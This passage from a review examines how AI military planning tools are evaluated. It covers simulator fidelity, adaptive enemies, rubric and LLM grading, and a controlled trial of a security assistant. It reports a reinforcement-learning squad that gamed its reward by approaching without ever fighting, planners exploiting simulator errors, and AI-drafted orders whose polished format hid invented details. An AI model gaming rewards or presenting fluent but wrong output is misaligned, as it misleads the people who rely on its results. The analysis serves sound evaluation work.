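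A simulator can still rank plans well if its errors affect most of them about equally, as when every rifle is a fifth too deadly. Errors that affect some plans more than others distort the ranking. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool for small Army units that runs battles in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin. The simulated soldiers can't enter buildings, take cover in them, call for artillery or send scouts ahead. A plan to clear the village house by house would get no credit for its main advantage, while a dash across open ground might look better than it is. Corbett considers the output "shallow", but still useful for estimating movement times, firing ranges and where to evacuate casualties.

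TigerClaw's units are less realistic. An Abrams tank is a StarCraft siege tank with altered speed, range and damage, and mechanised infantry is a Hellion, a light buggy in the original game. These changes make the game convenient for comparing planners, but showing that a winning plan would also succeed in a real battle at a river would take much more evidence.

### Enemies that adapt

A fixed enemy makes fragile plans look good. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by running plans from the same LLMs against three enemies. One followed fixed rules, one was a general-purpose LLM (GLM-5), and one used a model trained on the simulator's own data to predict where the aircraft were heading. The planes followed their plans without any replanning, so the differences came from the enemy and from chance. Some of the success rates were:

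| Planner and setting | Rule-based enemy | LLM enemy | Predictive enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, easy | 7% | 67% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65% | 100% | 53% |

The predictive enemy was the toughest. The LLM enemy was easier to beat than the fixed-rule enemy in five of the six published comparisons and no tougher in the sixth. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of just 15 runs, so they are rough, but a gap like 67% to 7% is hard to attribute to chance. Using an LLM as the enemy therefore doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

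The choice of enemy can also reverse a ranking. Of seven plans that Huang and colleagues examined more closely, one had the highest success rate against an enemy without the prediction model (84 per cent) and the lowest against a predictive enemy with simpler training (50 per cent). Another went from lowest (62 per cent) to highest (90 per cent). Against the final version of the predictive enemy, both succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Luck may have caused part of the reversal, because the success rates against the simpler predictive enemy are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per plan. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys misled this simpler enemy, and if so, the second plan's 90 per cent success rate depended on an opponent that could be fooled in one particular way.

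LLM enemies may have consistent habits. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises a crisis simulation by Payne in which leading models, playing opposing states, scaled back their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. The models were playing national leaders in a nuclear crisis, so the finding may not apply to a battalion defending a bridge. If it did, a simulator with an LLM enemy would undervalue any plan that works by persuading the defenders to leave, such as one that cuts their supply road.

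A sensible test would run the plan against several simulated enemies that behave differently, and report its worst result along with its average. A commander who knows the real enemy well can give more weight to the result against the simulated enemy that most resembles it.

### Plans that exploit the simulator

A planner that learns from a simulator's score may find ways to raise the score without fighting well. Corbett's experiment seems to be an example. It used reinforcement learning, with no LLM, to train a squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad. After 3.8 hours of training, the rewards had leveled off, but the squad never destroyed the enemy and averaged zero kills and zero losses.

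Corbett's explanation is that the training settled early on paths that were better than nearby alternatives but far from the best. The published rewards may have encouraged this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or about 9.5 against ten soldiers. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002. If the squad made a decision at each of the 5,000 steps allowed, approaching slowly could earn up to 10 points without firing a shot. The penalty for moving away was only 0.0008, so even pacing back and forth earned a small net reward. TigerClaw's rule on retreats prevents this.

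The other results fit this reading. Corbett trained five versions, and the one with the highest average reward, 8.66, killed nobody. The only version that killed anyone killed an average of one enemy per battle and scored 2.04. Its reward didn't count individual kills or losses, but counting them would have raised its score by only about 0.2. Scholl and colleagues had warned that people without military knowledge may not recognise bad behaviour well enough to write a suitable reward. Here an Army researcher wrote the rewards and revealed the problem by publishing the kill counts beside the scores.

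Corbett now plans to start the training from the squad leader's own plan and let the software improve on it. This should keep the squad from wandering, though the software could still learn to exploit the same rewards.

A planner can also exploit errors in the combat rules. In the simulator that Huang and colleagues used, a missile can hit an aircraft at its maximum range but never beyond it. If that range is 40 km, a route that stays 41 km away is safe in the simulator, and a planner that searches thousands of routes will tend to find it. But if the real missile sometimes reaches 43 km, an aircraft on that route could be hit.

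COA-GPT didn't train on TigerClaw's score, so it had less opportunity to learn such tricks than agents with 112,000 practice battles. But the problem returns if a staff generates many COAs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 100 plans all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the simulator's errors push each estimate up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring plan will then appear to succeed about 75 per cent of the time, or about 65 per cent if there are only ten plans. More rollouts don't help, because the simulator repeats the same errors each time. Testing the chosen plan in a second simulator, built on different assumptions, would catch some of these overestimates.

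### GenWar, Global 21 and Mindgame

Professional military simulations are more detailed than StarCraft but harder to use. To try an idea in AFSIM, a US framework for modelling weapons and battles, an analyst normally writes down how each ship or aircraft should behave, codes it and studies the output. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built GenWar, a system in which an LLM does this work. Its test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, any of which could be a person or an LLM. The laboratory has set up a new scenario in under two weeks and hopes to cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to a few days.

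A later announcement from Johns Hopkins APL (2025) describes two versions of GenWar. In GenWar Sim, players describe their moves in ordinary language and the system turns them into an AFSIM run. GenWar TTX uses AI agents as advisers and enemy leaders in tabletop exercises, where officials talk through a crisis. Its developers expect it to run hundreds of games within days. According to NextGen Defense, the laboratory is also adapting GenWar for classified networks.

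The laboratory says the answer to whether an LLM could do the analyst's job is "a resounding yes", but its announcements include no error rates. These matter most for the translation step. If a player writes "hold the destroyers back until we find the submarine" and the LLM drops the condition, the destroyers sail at once, and AFSIM simulates the wrong plan, however accurately. The laboratory could measure how often this happens by comparing the LLM's translations of a few hundred instructions with versions that analysts have already coded by hand.

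Simulation can also support a game played mainly by people. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, which the US Naval War College ran for the Pacific Fleet. More than 700 participants played for nine 20-hour days, while simulation helped decide the results of combat and the organisers tried out AI tools for analysing the game in progress. Such a game shows how real officers react to one another, which a script cannot do. However, it provides only a single rollout of a plan, and repeating it 50 times would be impractical.

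The Mindgame tournament could provide many more human games. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that US service members, civilian officials and contractors could apply to play online against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The AI uses game theory to generate courses of action and change them as the battle develops. Only a separate tool, which discusses the game with players afterwards, uses an LLM. The organisers scheduled the tournament to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public in its first days.

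Mindgame's results won't be direct evidence about LLM planners. Both sides adjust their moves throughout, so a win will depend on command during the battle as well as the initial plan. The tournament should still show how much skilled humans differ from one another, which a single expert can't. An opponent that beats most of them would also be a much harder test for COA-GPT than TigerClaw's script.

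LLMs that explain simulation results need separate testing. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had models write reports on simulated battles, covering five cases with ten trials each. Three people and three LLMs graded the reports. Splitting the work into steps and adding calculation tools raised the grades. For example, the human graders' score for the best model's summary of repeated trials rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10. But accuracy made up only 30 per cent of the grade, and appearance 20 per cent. The combined grade can't show how often a report gave the wrong number of losses, which a commander would most need to know.

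### How much an LLM's decisions vary

Even a perfect simulator would score only the COA it was given, and the same LLM might write a different one if prompted again. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a president during a crisis modelled on Taiwan. The models answered in free text rather than choosing from a list of options. In each simulation, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

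They compared each pair of texts using BERTScore, which converts the words into numbers that reflect their meaning in context and measures how closely the words match. Inconsistency is one minus that score, so identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the scale, they altered ordinary answers in three ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated an inconsistency of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning.

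All five models were inconsistent by this standard. GPT-4 varied the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied the least. Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve the problem, because rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could then alter the answers more than random sampling did. These models are all at least two years old, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

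The method needs adapting for COAs. "Attack from the north at dawn" and "attack from the south at dawn" differ by one word, so a text measure may rate them as similar although the plans are opposite. It may also overstate the difference between two COAs that have the same main attack but different supply arrangements. When the output is structured, as COA-GPT's is, software can compare the decisions directly by counting how many units get the same target or use the same bridge. If a model sends the main attack north 60 per cent of the time and south 40 per cent, two independent runs will agree on the direction only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

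Averages can hide variation between runs. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), a finance paper, ran the same GPT-5-family model twice with identical inputs to invent economic shocks. Only 54 per cent of the individual growth figures matched exactly, but the average inflation effects were almost the same, at 0.842 and 0.845 percentage points. Users couldn't set the temperature to zero for that model family. A researcher could rely on such results to report the model's average performance, but a commander who asks for one COA gets the output of a single run, which could differ from the next.

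Differences between models can be larger still. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini often went to war in the basic version of a game, while Claude Sonnet mostly cooperated. Adding more rival powers made war 5 to 30 percentage points more common for all four models tested. LLM wargames may therefore be better at showing the direction of a change's effect than at estimating the probability of war. A staff could likewise use them to test whether moving the reserve improves a plan, rather than to estimate the plan's chance of success.

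To find out where the variation comes from, a researcher could write the same mission in ten different wordings, generate five COAs from each and run every COA twice. That takes 100 rollouts, twice as many as Goecks and Waytowich used per variant. For a system of several agents, the researcher would have to rerun the whole chain for each COA, since an early difference can change every later step. If most of the variation came from the wording, a standard prompt would help. If it came from differences between COAs generated from the same prompt, officers would do better to generate several and compare them. If two rollouts of the same COA often ended differently, the plan would be risky even if the model recommended it consistently.

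## Grading machine plans against staff plans

A simulator scores a plan by rules written in advance. An experienced officer can notice problems the rules leave out, such as an order so complicated that tired company commanders will get it wrong. Researchers therefore also give a human staff and an AI system the same mission and have officers score what each produces against a rubric, a list of what to look for and how many points each item is worth.

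The design of the test can affect whether machine or staff plans score higher. Researchers have to choose the rubric, the number of graders, and whether graders know who wrote each plan. They also have to decide whether the machine and the staff get the same time and information, and measure how closely the graders agree.

### CADET's blind comparison

One of the most careful published comparisons dates from the early 2000s and involved no LLM. Officers sketched a brigade COA, and CADET, a rule-based Army planning program, used it to fill in the synchronisation matrix, the timetable that lines up the units' actions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes how CADET's developers compared these matrices with ones that human staffs had written by hand for five scenarios drawn from Army exercises.

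The experimenters typed up two versions of each staff matrix, one unchanged and one with standard terms and corrected spelling so that it looked machine-made. They also made a second copy of each CADET matrix, adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations so that it looked like staff work. This gave 20 packages. Nine officers each graded four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same scenario, on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical current quality.

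CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine officers each graded four packages, which gives about 18 gradings per side and a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points on the difference. CADET's plans could therefore have been anywhere from about 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1 point better. The test is decent evidence against a large gap but weak evidence that the two were equal.

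The staff plans also scored below 5, the supposedly typical score. Anyone who had graded only CADET's plans might have concluded that they were worse than normal staff work, so human plans need to be graded alongside machine plans.

The developers published the averages for the undisguised plans, and the averages for the disguised ones follow from the totals if each version received about the same number of grades:

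| | Tidy, machine-like style | Untidy, human-like style |
|---|---|---|
| Staff plans | about 4.9 | 3.9 |
| CADET plans | 4.4 | about 4.0 |

Tidying the staff plans raised their average by about a point without changing their content. With around nine gradings in each cell, the increase could be chance. But a researcher who compared only the undisguised plans would have reported that the machine was ahead, 4.4 to 3.9.

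Even with the disguise, CADET's matrices were unusually detailed, and some judges strongly disliked that. Their comments suggest that these judges thought staff officers had wasted time on the detail and that they hadn't guessed a machine was involved.

The staffs took an estimated 16 person-hours per plan. CADET took two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each matrix, changing at most 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. That is about one-fortieth of the labour, although the graded plans were partly the officer's work. Humans had already chosen the COA in every case, so the test doesn't show whether software can choose a good one.

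### The staff college's equivalence scores

The Command and General Staff College experiment, which Small Wars Journal published in April 2026, used LLM agents but made a much looser comparison. Fourteen students did mission analysis the usual way, with minimal AI support, while two others built and ran the agents. The larger group took about 5 hours, although its listed task times add up to 5.5. The pair took 2 hours, including one to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the larger group spent about 70 person-hours and the pair spent 4.

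The AI-written brief scored "60% equivalence" to the students' brief. Without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, it scored 90%. The intelligence products scored 30%, mainly because the agents couldn't draw the graphics.

These figures are hard to interpret because the article doesn't identify the graders, explain what counted as a match, or mention blinding. It defines 100 per cent as an exact match to the human product, so the score can't show where a machine brief is better than the students' brief. If the order contained ten constraints and the students found eight, a machine brief with the same eight would be fully equivalent, while one that found all ten could lose marks for being different. The article rates the agents' problem and mission statements as clearer than the students', but the equivalence score can't reflect that.

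The overall figure also depends on how many maps the brief needed, so the same agents would have scored higher on a mission that needed fewer. If the figure is an average over slides, then a third of the slides were visual if those slides scored zero, and half were if they scored 30 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an unreliable guide to quality, because the AI brief had no risk assessment, and a commander might send it back for that alone.

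The experiment covered mission analysis, not COA development, and involved one scenario and one human staff. It is reasonable evidence that two people with agents can produce a usable first draft of the written parts with far less labour. To compare quality in a way that let either side win, the college could have graded each brief separately against a list of tasks, constraints and risks drawn up by the scenario's writers.

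### Locked Shields and the single reference plan

Using an equivalence score means assuming that the human plan is the right one to match. The cyber defence exercise Locked Shields 2025 shows how much expert plans can differ. NATO gave 17 teams the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order, and each team had to defend a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen, 2026) compared the teams' approaches with plans written by AI agents.

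The teams' plans could not be obtained, so the study used after-action reports, in which most teams explained their approach. These reports are a weaker source because a team writing after the exercise may leave out parts of the plan that it abandoned.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen built five agents. The simplest had only a short prompt, and the most elaborate had a document store, hand-picked background material and a tool that wargamed the plan. They ran each agent three times on each of three models, including GPT-5, and kept the most comprehensive and coherent plan from each set of three. Three experts who had led national teams then scored the 15 resulting plans from 1 to 10. The experts also judged whether each plan was executable and whether its priorities and use of people were reasonable, answering yes, partially or no.

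The best agent, which had hand-picked material but no wargaming tool, produced a plan that scored 7 out of 10, and 80 per cent for executability. The percentage averages the experts' opinions and does not measure how often a plan would be viable. For example, two answers of "yes" and one of "partially" average 83 per cent. The last agent wargamed this plan to improve it, but the revised plan focused too heavily on partly invented technical details and no longer had the complete list of systems to defend.

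The experts scored no human plans, so it is unknown whether a typical human team would have scored above or below 7. Blinding was also impossible, since every plan came from a machine. The paper describes the experts' analysis as "relatively cohesive" but gives no individual scores or agreement statistic, so the average of 7 could come from scores of 7, 7 and 7 or from 4, 8 and 9.

Keeping the best of three attempts probably raised the scores too. If attempts by the same agent vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three will be about 0.85 points above average. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers picked the most complete and coherent attempt, not the one the experts scored highest. Still, someone who runs the agent once shouldn't expect the published result.

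The comparison with the human teams is more informative. The agents proposed teams that were on average 85 per cent smaller than the real ones. However, the high-performing teams were also 23 per cent smaller than average, so the average wasn't the right target. If the average team had 200 people, the high-performing teams would have had about 154 and the agents would have proposed about 30, which still looks far too low.

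More than 93 per cent of the agents' organisations were also flat, whereas most of the real teams had a layer of leaders between the commander and the squads. Sarjakivi and Moilanen point out that larger organisations usually need more layers. The agents' organisations may therefore have been flat because they were small, in which case a rubric that deducted points for both size and structure would penalise one mistake twice.

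Using one team's plan as the reference would have penalized the other 16 expert teams for choices that were different but sound. A better method is to score each human plan against the other 16 and check whether the machine's plan scores within the same range. A plan outside that range could still be brilliant, but it would deserve a closer look.

Grading against a single reference makes more sense for narrow tasks. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* uses one human-written scenario, Pacific Aegis, as its "gold-standard" for agents whose tasks include turning unit positions into the movement section of an order. The positions determine much of that text, whereas the choice of where to attack has far more good answers.

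### Writing the rubric

A rubric can replace a reference plan by listing what any sound answer should contain. For MA-Bench, the mission analysis test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required each rubric item to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer and cite doctrine or the scenario documents. A directive to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" therefore becomes two items. The rubric gives no credit for style or formatting.

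Each requirement has a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on its importance. The rubric also lists specific wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which cost 5 or 9 points:

score = (weights of requirements met − weights of wrong moves made) / total weight of all requirements

A small rubric might have three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and a 9-point penalty for one mistake. A brief that meets the two most important requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.88. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. Counting the four items equally would give both briefs three out of four.

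The weights barely changed the ranking of the 20 models, but the wrong moves are still worth reporting separately. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth overall but made the fewest wrong moves, at 3.1 per brief, so a commander who cares most about avoiding false certainty might prefer it to the top-ranked model.

A rubric for COAs should test what the units will do as well as what the text mentions. For example, a plan can easily mention a hospital, so the rubric should also check whether any unit fires on the hospital. *WARBENCH* (2026) applies both kinds of test to legal compliance. Three military-law experts broke legal principles down into checklists, which an LLM uses to check whether a COA identifies the necessary constraints and keeps to the permitted actions.

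A rubric can't give credit for a good idea that its writers didn't think of, such as an approach route they had all dismissed. A higher rubric score also doesn't necessarily mean a better plan. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that showing that higher MA-Bench scores do mean better plans would require experts to rate whole briefs against the source documents. They would also like some human-written briefs for comparison, but each takes a planning team a week or more.

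Gallitelli criticises COA-GPT's three metrics (total score, friendly losses and enemy losses) because counting enemy losses can favour a battle of attrition over a manoeuvre that goes around the enemy. The metrics also omit civilian harm, the population's will and long-term consequences. He wants each COA to include confidence estimates, risk intervals and probabilistic assessments, and wants systems to hand the decision to a human when their uncertainty passes a set threshold.

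Under this approach, a COA might come with a 60 to 75 per cent chance of taking the objective and an expected loss of three to eight units. A commander can use that more easily than a score of 200, provided the estimates are accurate. One standard check is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the plan succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so a system that averages above 0.25 is less useful than that fixed forecast.

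Researchers could run this check on hundreds of rollouts, but it would show only that the system can predict the simulator. Gallitelli also doesn't specify how to measure the population's will or offer a rubric for grading staff plans. Still, human staffs could make the same kind of forecasts, so researchers could compare them directly with the system on something other than writing.

### How closely graders agree

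Two graders who agree on most items may be doing so partly by chance. If each passes 60 per cent of the items at random, they will agree on 52 per cent of them (0.6² + 0.4²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 73 per cent of the items, κ is (0.73 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

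Four qualified planners graded the same 190 rubric verdicts for MA-Bench. Their agreement was only moderate, even though the rubric's yes-or-no items were written to leave little room for judgment. The average κ between pairs of planners was 0.43, with a range of 0.30 to 0.60, and the planners split two against two on 26 verdicts. A grade out of 10 for a whole plan leaves much more room for judgment, and CADET's judges left sharply different comments on the same product.

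The number of graders therefore matters a lot. If officers' grades for the same plan have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of three officers' grades has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Reducing it to one point takes about 15 officers. The 2-point spread in CADET's test includes differences between plans, so graders probably disagree somewhat less than that, but three is still a small panel.

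Adding graders won't correct a bias they all share or settle disagreements about priorities, such as when one officer accepts heavy losses for speed and another doesn't. In that case, the average grade hides the most useful information, so researchers should publish the individual grades.

### Language models as graders

LLM graders make large tests practical. In one check of MA-Bench, a second LLM regraded 1,050 briefs, which took 131,985 verdicts. An officer spending a minute on each verdict would need about 2,200 hours.

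MA-Bench's main grader, GPT-5.6, agreed with the planners' majority on 78 per cent of the 164 verdicts that had a majority. Including the 26 verdicts on which the planners were evenly split, and counting each as half right, lowers the figure to 74 per cent. The grader's average κ with the individual planners was 0.40, close to the planners' average of 0.43 with one another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that it grades like a fifth planner. That is a fair description, but it also means that the grader disagrees with the planners fairly often, as they do with one another.

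The moderate agreement may have more to do with the task than with LLMs. *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional work outside the military, found a κ of about 0.60 between its two best LLM graders and human experts, and 0.59 among the experts themselves.

Scores can change with the grader. On a common set of briefs, Claude Opus 5's work scored 0.57 when graded by GPT-5.6 and 0.65 when graded by Claude Opus 5 itself. Claude Opus 5 gave every model's work higher scores, not just its own, and the ranking changed little. None of the three LLM graders favoured its own family by more than 0.03. These graders are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether a brief is good enough to use.

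The favouritism check compared only AI models and included no human-written briefs, so it couldn't show whether LLM graders are biased towards machine prose over staff prose. This is the most important bias to rule out when comparing the two.

Researchers also need to hide an LLM's scores from the human graders who check them. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert rated 180 outputs on sheets that already showed the LLM's scores. The expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the LLM's, but the paper says that seeing the scores probably inflated this figure. Because there was only one expert, the study also couldn't measure how well two humans would have agreed.

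Huang and colleagues had an LLM and human experts each rank seven air-strike plans from their written content, and compared the rankings with a simulator's. The rank correlation works out to 0.82 for the LLM and 0.96 for the experts, who differed from the simulator only in the order of the top two plans.

This suggests that experts can predict much of a simulator's results, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven plans and the paper doesn't report how many experts took part. The basis of the simulator's ranking is also unclear. The ranking puts Plan 7 last, but in another of the paper's tests a plan with the same label had the highest success rate of the seven, at 73 per cent. If they are the same plan, the ranking must depend heavily on something other than success.

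### When good writing hides a bad plan

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe an exercise at Fort Polk in which their brigade's planners developed the course of action themselves and talked it through aloud. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order. Across the planning cycle, the staff found AI output with wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures and movement times off by 30 to 60 minutes.

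A grader who sees only the finished order would miss most of these errors. To find them, a grader needs the original order, a map and enough time to check the finished order against both.

Fluent writing misleads graders because it used to be a useful sign of a sound plan. A staff that produces a complete order in the correct format has usually had the time and skill to think the operation through, so an officer with 20 plans to read can reasonably let format influence the grade. An LLM produces the same format whether or not the plan is sound. In the air traffic control study, models scored highly on conciseness and callsign handling but poorly on operational correctness. A rubric that weighted these qualities equally would let high scores for form offset dangerous instructions.

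Length can have a similar effect. The correlation between a model's score and the length of its briefs was 0.26 with MA-Bench's 3,000-word limit and 0.70 without it. Without the limit, Claude Opus 5 also rose from third place to first. The longer briefs contained more of the required points, but staff would have to spend more time reading them.

Blinding removes the effect of knowing who wrote a plan, but graders may still recognise an LLM's style. Researchers can test this by asking graders, after they grade each plan, to guess whether staff or an LLM wrote it. If the graders are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

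An editor who doesn't know who wrote each plan could remove differences in style by putting all the plans into the same short template, with a task, purpose and timing for each unit. The editor must preserve any errors, such as a reserve that arrives before it sets out. An LLM could do the rewriting, but it might fix or introduce errors without flagging them, so a second person should compare the versions. Level of detail is harder to equalise, as CADET's matrices showed, because cutting detail can change the plan.

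The common format also hides how clearly the original order was written, which matters because subordinates have to understand an order to carry it out. Researchers could test clarity separately by giving company commanders the original order and asking them to explain their part in it.

Adversarial review makes graders focus on a plan's substance rather than its prose. A red team gets the same fixed time with each plan, say an hour, to find a way to defeat it. A referee then checks each claimed flaw against the map and the original order, and only confirmed flaws count. A vague plan gives the red team little to attack, so adversarial review works best alongside a rubric that penalises missing parts.

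Researchers could also test how well graders find errors by planting known mistakes in some of the plans, such as the inverted phase lines from Fort Polk, and counting how many they catch. If the graders catch only three out of ten, their high grades for the other plans are weak evidence that those plans are sound.

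## Testing planners who work with the tool

Graders and simulators can score a plan but can't show whether it helps a staff make better decisions. Even a good draft can do harm if reading it takes time the officers need for other work.

Suppose planners working alone choose a sound COA 70 per cent of the time. With a correct machine draft in front of them, they do so 90 per cent of the time. With a flawed one they manage only 40 per cent, because some of them go along with it. If *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, then:

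share of sound decisions with the tool = 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time raises these planners from 70 to 80 per cent. One that is right 60 per cent of the time leaves them at 70, and a less reliable tool makes them worse. A viability rate is an estimate of *p*, but the 90 and 40 per cent figures depend on the planners, their training and the time they have, so researchers have to watch people plan to measure them.

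### What a controlled trial measures

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign planners to work with or without the tool, give both groups comparable missions, and score their decisions. The assignment is random so that the most enthusiastic officers don't all end up in one group. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates the effect of having access to the tool. The averages should include planners who had the tool but ignored it, because some officers in a real headquarters will ignore it too.

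Researchers can compare planners who use the tool with a separate group who don't, or test each planner both with and without it. The second design, called repeated measures, usually needs far fewer people. Someone who is slow with the tool is probably slow without it, and comparing people with themselves cancels out those differences in speed. But people improve with practice. If everyone worked without the tool first, that improvement would look like a benefit of the tool, so researchers vary the order.

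### The CAE/Dstl trial

Price and colleagues ran a repeated-measures trial of the CAE/Dstl assistant, which suggests next steps to a user guarding a simulated site. The ten participants (five men and five women, average age 45) worked for CAE's British defence and security business and had no military experience.

Each participant did one quiet and one busy session with the assistant, and one of each without it. A quiet session had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes. A busy session had fourteen, and several could be active at once. In the sessions without the assistant, its inactive window stayed on the screen, which kept the layout the same.

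The task was simple enough for beginners. For example, a user might send the drone to check on someone loitering near the site, learn that the person is a lost civilian, and send the security guard to help. A threat counted as investigated once the user sent at least one unit to identify it, and as resolved once all the necessary units dealt with it. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. After each session, they filled in questionnaires on workload and usability, and on trust if they had used the assistant.

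The researchers read the assistant's logs and judged most of its suggestions credible, although they didn't measure accuracy objectively. For a hostile intruder, it proposed sending the armed unit while the drone tracked the person's movements. These suggestions did not lead to better results:

| Average per session | Quiet, no AI | Quiet, AI | Busy, no AI | Busy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
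| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds until investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds from investigation to resolution | 69.1 | 89.6 | 64.1 | 50.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. The p-values for the assistant's overall effect on threats resolved (p = .651), time until investigation (p = .681) and time to resolution (p = .750) were all far above that threshold.

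One difference was statistically significant, and it favoured working without the assistant. In busy sessions, participants investigated 83.6 per cent of threats on their own but only 67.1 per cent with the assistant (t(9) = 4.44, p = .006 after correcting for four comparisons). That is about 2.3 fewer threats out of fourteen (95 per cent interval roughly 1.1 to 3.5). The quiet sessions could not show an improvement on this measure because every participant investigated every threat without the assistant.

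Participants may have missed more because they were looking at the assistant. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time on it and about a quarter less time on the rest of the screen. In busy sessions, time on the map fell from 386 to 312 seconds and time on the event messages from 92 to 65 seconds. When looking at the assistant, they were mostly reading, since a typical session had about four yes-or-no replies to it and one specific question.

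Distraction is probably to blame, as Price and colleagues argue, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the advice. In busy sessions, participants resolved about 62 per cent of the threats they had investigated when they had the assistant and 50 per cent when they didn't. Perhaps the assistant led them to finish one job before starting the next. The scores also count a false alarm the same as an armed attack, so they don't show whether the skipped threats mattered. The paper doesn't report how often participants followed a suggestion, so readers can't tell whether the assistant failed to help because its advice was poor or because people ignored it.

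Participants rated their workload higher and usability slightly lower with the assistant, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .087 and p = .302). Of the six parts of the workload scale, only perceived time pressure rose significantly (p = .019). The abstract therefore overstates the results by reporting a negative effect on perceived workload and usability.

Trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 in quiet sessions to 52.5 in busy ones (p = .029), and ratings of its reliability and competence fell from 79.5 to 62.0 (p = .002). The trial didn't measure whether the assistant's advice also got worse in the busy sessions, so it's unclear whether the participants were right to trust it less.

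The paper's main analysis also seems to treat its ten participants as 40 different people. The paper describes the analysis as repeated-measures and reports results in the form F(1, 36), but ten people tested in four conditions should give F(1, 9). The 36 would be correct for 40 different people, and the published averages and standard deviations reproduce several of the F values on that assumption. An analysis of this kind doesn't compare each person with themselves, which is the main advantage of testing everyone in every condition, and it can hide real effects. A correct analysis might find that the assistant did raise workload. The drop in investigated threats isn't affected, because it comes from a separate test that did make that comparison.

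### What ten participants can miss

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of participants and on *d*, the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of the benefit from person to person. For a repeated-measures trial with 80 per cent power, the number of people needed is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 / *d*² + 2

Ten people are enough only if *d* is about 1. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, which many armies would happily pay for, a ten-person trial would detect it only 29 per cent of the time. Smaller benefits need much larger trials:

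| True benefit, in standard deviations | People needed if each works both ways | People needed in two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 352 |

(The two columns are comparable if a person's scores with and without the tool have a correlation of 0.5.)

With the same correlation, the CAE/Dstl assistant would have had to cut the 73-second investigation time in busy sessions by about 32 seconds for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The researchers corrected for four comparisons, which raises the required benefit to about 1.3 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval for the assistant's effect on threats resolved in busy sessions would run from about 11 points worse to 10 points better. The trial is good evidence that this assistant didn't bring a large improvement, but it can't rule out that the assistant helped people resolve one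 more threat in every fourteen.

The result may also not apply to officers. Beginners had to learn both the simulator and the assistant within 90 minutes, while a trained user would have more attention to spare. But an officer who already knows what to do has less to gain from advice. Price and colleagues also asked participants to use the assistant however they wished, to help find its limitations, so some may have been testing it instead of guarding the site. Newer models would probably give better advice, but a user would still have to look away from the map to read it.

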